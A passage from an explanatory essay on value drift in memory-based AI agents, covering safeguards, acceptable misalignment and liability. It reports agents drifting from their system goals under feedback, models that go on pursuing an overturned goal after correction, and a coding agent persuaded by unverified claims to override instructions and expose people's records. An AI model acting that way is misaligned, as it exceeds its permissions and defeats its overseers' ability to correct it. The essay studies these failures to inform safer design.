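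The assistant has reasons to obey the norm. Newcomers often misread norms, and when a resident complains about his radiator every hour, a nurse may have already fixed it on Monday. Staff also couldn't rely on an assistant that ignored every norm it disapproved of. These are good reasons to follow a norm about slippers at dinner, but they are much weaker here because the residents who suffer from the norm have no say in it.

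The assistant could protect those residents immediately by resisting, for example by turning up the heating itself. But it may have the facts wrong, and the coding experiment shows how easily unverified claims can persuade an agent to override its instructions.

Escalating to someone who can investigate helps only if that person doesn't share the norm. If the ward manager started the habit, reporting it to her achieves nothing. Designers would have to name someone outside the ward in advance, such as an inspector or a residents' advocate.

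The assistant should probably escalate while refusing to take part. It keeps recording every complaint, whoever makes it, and reports the pattern to the outside contact, which does little harm if the staff turn out to be right. The assistant leaves the heating alone and goes further only where a fixed rule requires it, for instance if a resident complains of chest pain.

The assistant first has to notice that something is wrong, and it can't learn this from the staff's reactions. It could compare how often complaints from different groups of residents lead to action. A large gap is a good reason for somebody to investigate, though it doesn't prove neglect.

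### What each safeguard misses

#### Fixed limits

Fixed limits stay in place no matter how much feedback an agent receives, but its learned values can still drift within them. For example, a ban on sharing health data without consent can stay in force while what the assistant counts as consent gets looser every month.

#### Ranked authority

AI companies also rank the people who give an agent instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec puts OpenAI's rules above instructions from the developer of a product, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Text that the model merely reads, such as a quoted letter, has no authority by default. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should trust Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses that build products with Claude), then users. This ranking isn't strict. For example, an operator can't stop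 Claude from referring a user to emergency services when a life is at risk.

A ranking of developer, operator and user helps when their instructions conflict, but much drift happens without any such conflict. Menon and colleagues gave models one goal in the system instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message. Qwen3-235B followed the system instructions more often than any other model except the two GPT-5 models, yet it was among the models most prone to drift. The ranking also leaves out the neighbour.

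Correcting the instructions at the top doesn't always work either. When the researchers reversed the goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning kept pursuing the old one.

#### Reminders and filters

Designers can tell an agent not to rely too much on its memory. When Shao and colleagues told models to treat memories as reference only, the average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, the share of settings it made worse fell from 50 to 33 per cent, still far above the 7 per cent with neutral memories.

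They also tried a filter that removes irrelevant memories before the model sees them. It worked perfectly when the memories had nothing to do with the task. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through about 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Relevance can be hard to spot. For example, if a user follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics, that matters for planning meals because it suggests that the user is vegetarian.

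#### Expiry

If learned rules expire, drift starts again each time. Resetting the privacy weight to 0.5 after every ten rounds would keep it from falling below 0.34. But the same feedback would push it down again in each cycle, so the assistant would still send the message towards the end. Expiry also removes lessons people want to keep, so the father would have to explain about his daughter's driving again.

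#### Logs

A log can record what the assistant learned, when and from whom. But no single entry in the privacy example would look alarming, so someone has to compare the assistant's current state with its original one.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring this difference with a program that turns the current memory and a trusted reference record into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then calculates the distance between them. The distance also grows when the father changes his mind, so it can't distinguish drift from adaptation. The distance might also be small between "tell my daughter" and "don't tell my daughter". The paper also warns that repeated summarising can change how strong a stored preference seems, which is a good reason for the log to keep people's original words.

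#### Rollback

Rollback restores an earlier version of the agent's memory. It suits cases like the refund, where a single entry caused the problem. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to find such entries by estimating how much each retrieved memory contributes to a possible shift in behaviour. When the shift comes from many small lessons, there may be no single entry to remove and no obvious earlier version to restore.

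Rollback can also do harm. If the father withdrew a permission last week, restoring last month's memory brings the permission back, so refusals should survive a rollback. A rollback also cannot recall messages already sent.

### How much misalignment is acceptable?

Some risk remains even if designers use all of these safeguards. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue in *Acceptable Misalignment* that full alignment is impossible, partly because values change and no authority can represent everyone's. They propose asking when the remaining misalignment is acceptable, because even a system closely aligned overall may learn something that people can't accept. The EU's AI Act will likewise require providers of high-risk systems to keep the remaining risk acceptable, but it doesn't fully determine how to judge that.

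Their answer is that the remaining risk must be limited and justified, and that its assessment must stay open to revision. In the father's home, this could mean:

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Limited | The assistant may get the timing of a reminder wrong, but it can't send health news to a new person without asking |
| Justified | The father bears the risk and has accepted it, with a real alternative such as a daily visit from a nurse |
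| Open to revision | Somebody reviews the arrangement every six months and whenever his health changes |

Whether a risk is limited depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how vulnerable the people exposed to it are, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether several minor risks add up. Frequent mistakes may be tolerable if they are easy to repair, but a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable.

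Justification requires more than consent. Van Lier and colleagues cite the philosopher Behnam Taebi, who distinguishes between people accepting a technology and the technology being ethically acceptable, since people may accept it only because they lack information or alternatives. If the father accepts the assistant because he would otherwise have to move into a care home he dreads, his agreement doesn't show that the risk is fair.

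Their example of why assessments must stay open is playground equipment that was safe until hotter summers made it burn children.

They also suggest setting the limits on learning while the robot works in an organisation such as a hospital or museum, where several people oversee what it learns. The behaviour that everyone involved finds acceptable would become an "authorized envelope", and the robot could later learn in private homes only within it.

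This order is sensible because mistakes are easier to catch in an organisation than in one man's kitchen. But an envelope drawn up in the care home could include the staff's habit of ignoring complaints, unless residents without families had a say. Norms may also not transfer, since care-home staff pass on health news at every shift change and the father's family doesn't. Van Lier and colleagues have not tested the framework, and they leave open who would oversee its stages.

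### What if the designers are wrong?

Measuring drift from the designers' intent makes little sense as a safeguard if that intent is mistaken. For example, in Menon and colleagues' second simulation, agents order the queue in an emergency room. They are told to put insured patients first, while reports of deaths and messages from the administration press them to put the sickest first. Critical patients have a 20 per cent chance of dying at each step, but an agent that starts treating them first gets a worse drift score. Most of the newer models kept putting insured patients first, which counts as a success.

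The researchers chose the two goals because they clearly conflict, not to recommend a hospital policy. Still, the simulation shows that the value of low drift depends on how good the goal is. Designers may also lack the standing to set the goal, since nobody in the father's home chose those designers.

This objection is a good reason not to treat drift as proof that an agent has gone wrong, but it doesn't justify relying on drift to correct the designers. Feedback moves an agent towards whatever the people around it reward, whether or not that is an improvement. In the emergency room, the pressure favoured a fairer rule, but in the coding experiment, it led Grok Code Fast 1 to expose people's records.

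Other people can at least read and criticise the designers' text, so when someone detects drift, the designers should review it with the people affected and either correct the agent or change the text. Until then, an agent that has strong reason to think an instruction is seriously wrong can decline it and say so to someone with authority. That is safer than quietly replacing the instruction with its own version.

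### Who answers for harm that follows from a user's reply?

Suppose the assistant asks the father whether it may tell his daughter about a missed tablet. He says yes, and she has an accident while driving over in the dark. Van Lier and colleagues suggest insurance for harm caused by malfunctions, and penalties for people who use a robot outside its intended scope, much as the owner of an exotic pet can lose a licence. Neither clearly covers this accident, because the assistant worked as intended and the father used it properly.

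A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each person could know and control. The father is responsible for giving up some of his privacy, but not for a risk that the question left out, such as an ice warning that the assistant had received and not mentioned. The designers are responsible for the wording of the question and for the actions they let a yes trigger. The company that runs the assistant is responsible for whose answers it accepts, including any the daughter gives for her father.

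Designers also have to allow for how people answer approval requests, since most testers of Anthropic's coding agent approved even a dangerous command. If a tired user approves the last in a long series of requests, the company can hardly claim that responsibility has passed to the user.

Drift makes responsibility harder to assign, because there may be no single reply that caused the assistant's action. If the assistant sent the message because six rounds of feedback had lowered the weight it gives to privacy, the father never decided that it should do so. He only reacted to six earlier events. The responsibility then lies mainly with those who chose how the assistant updates its weights and did not set an adequate minimum.

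That is a moral argument, and a court might divide liability differently. A record of the exact question, the answer and the rules in force at the time would help settle who is liable. The daughter shouldn't have to wait for that, so there is a good case for insurance that pays her before anyone establishes who was at fault.
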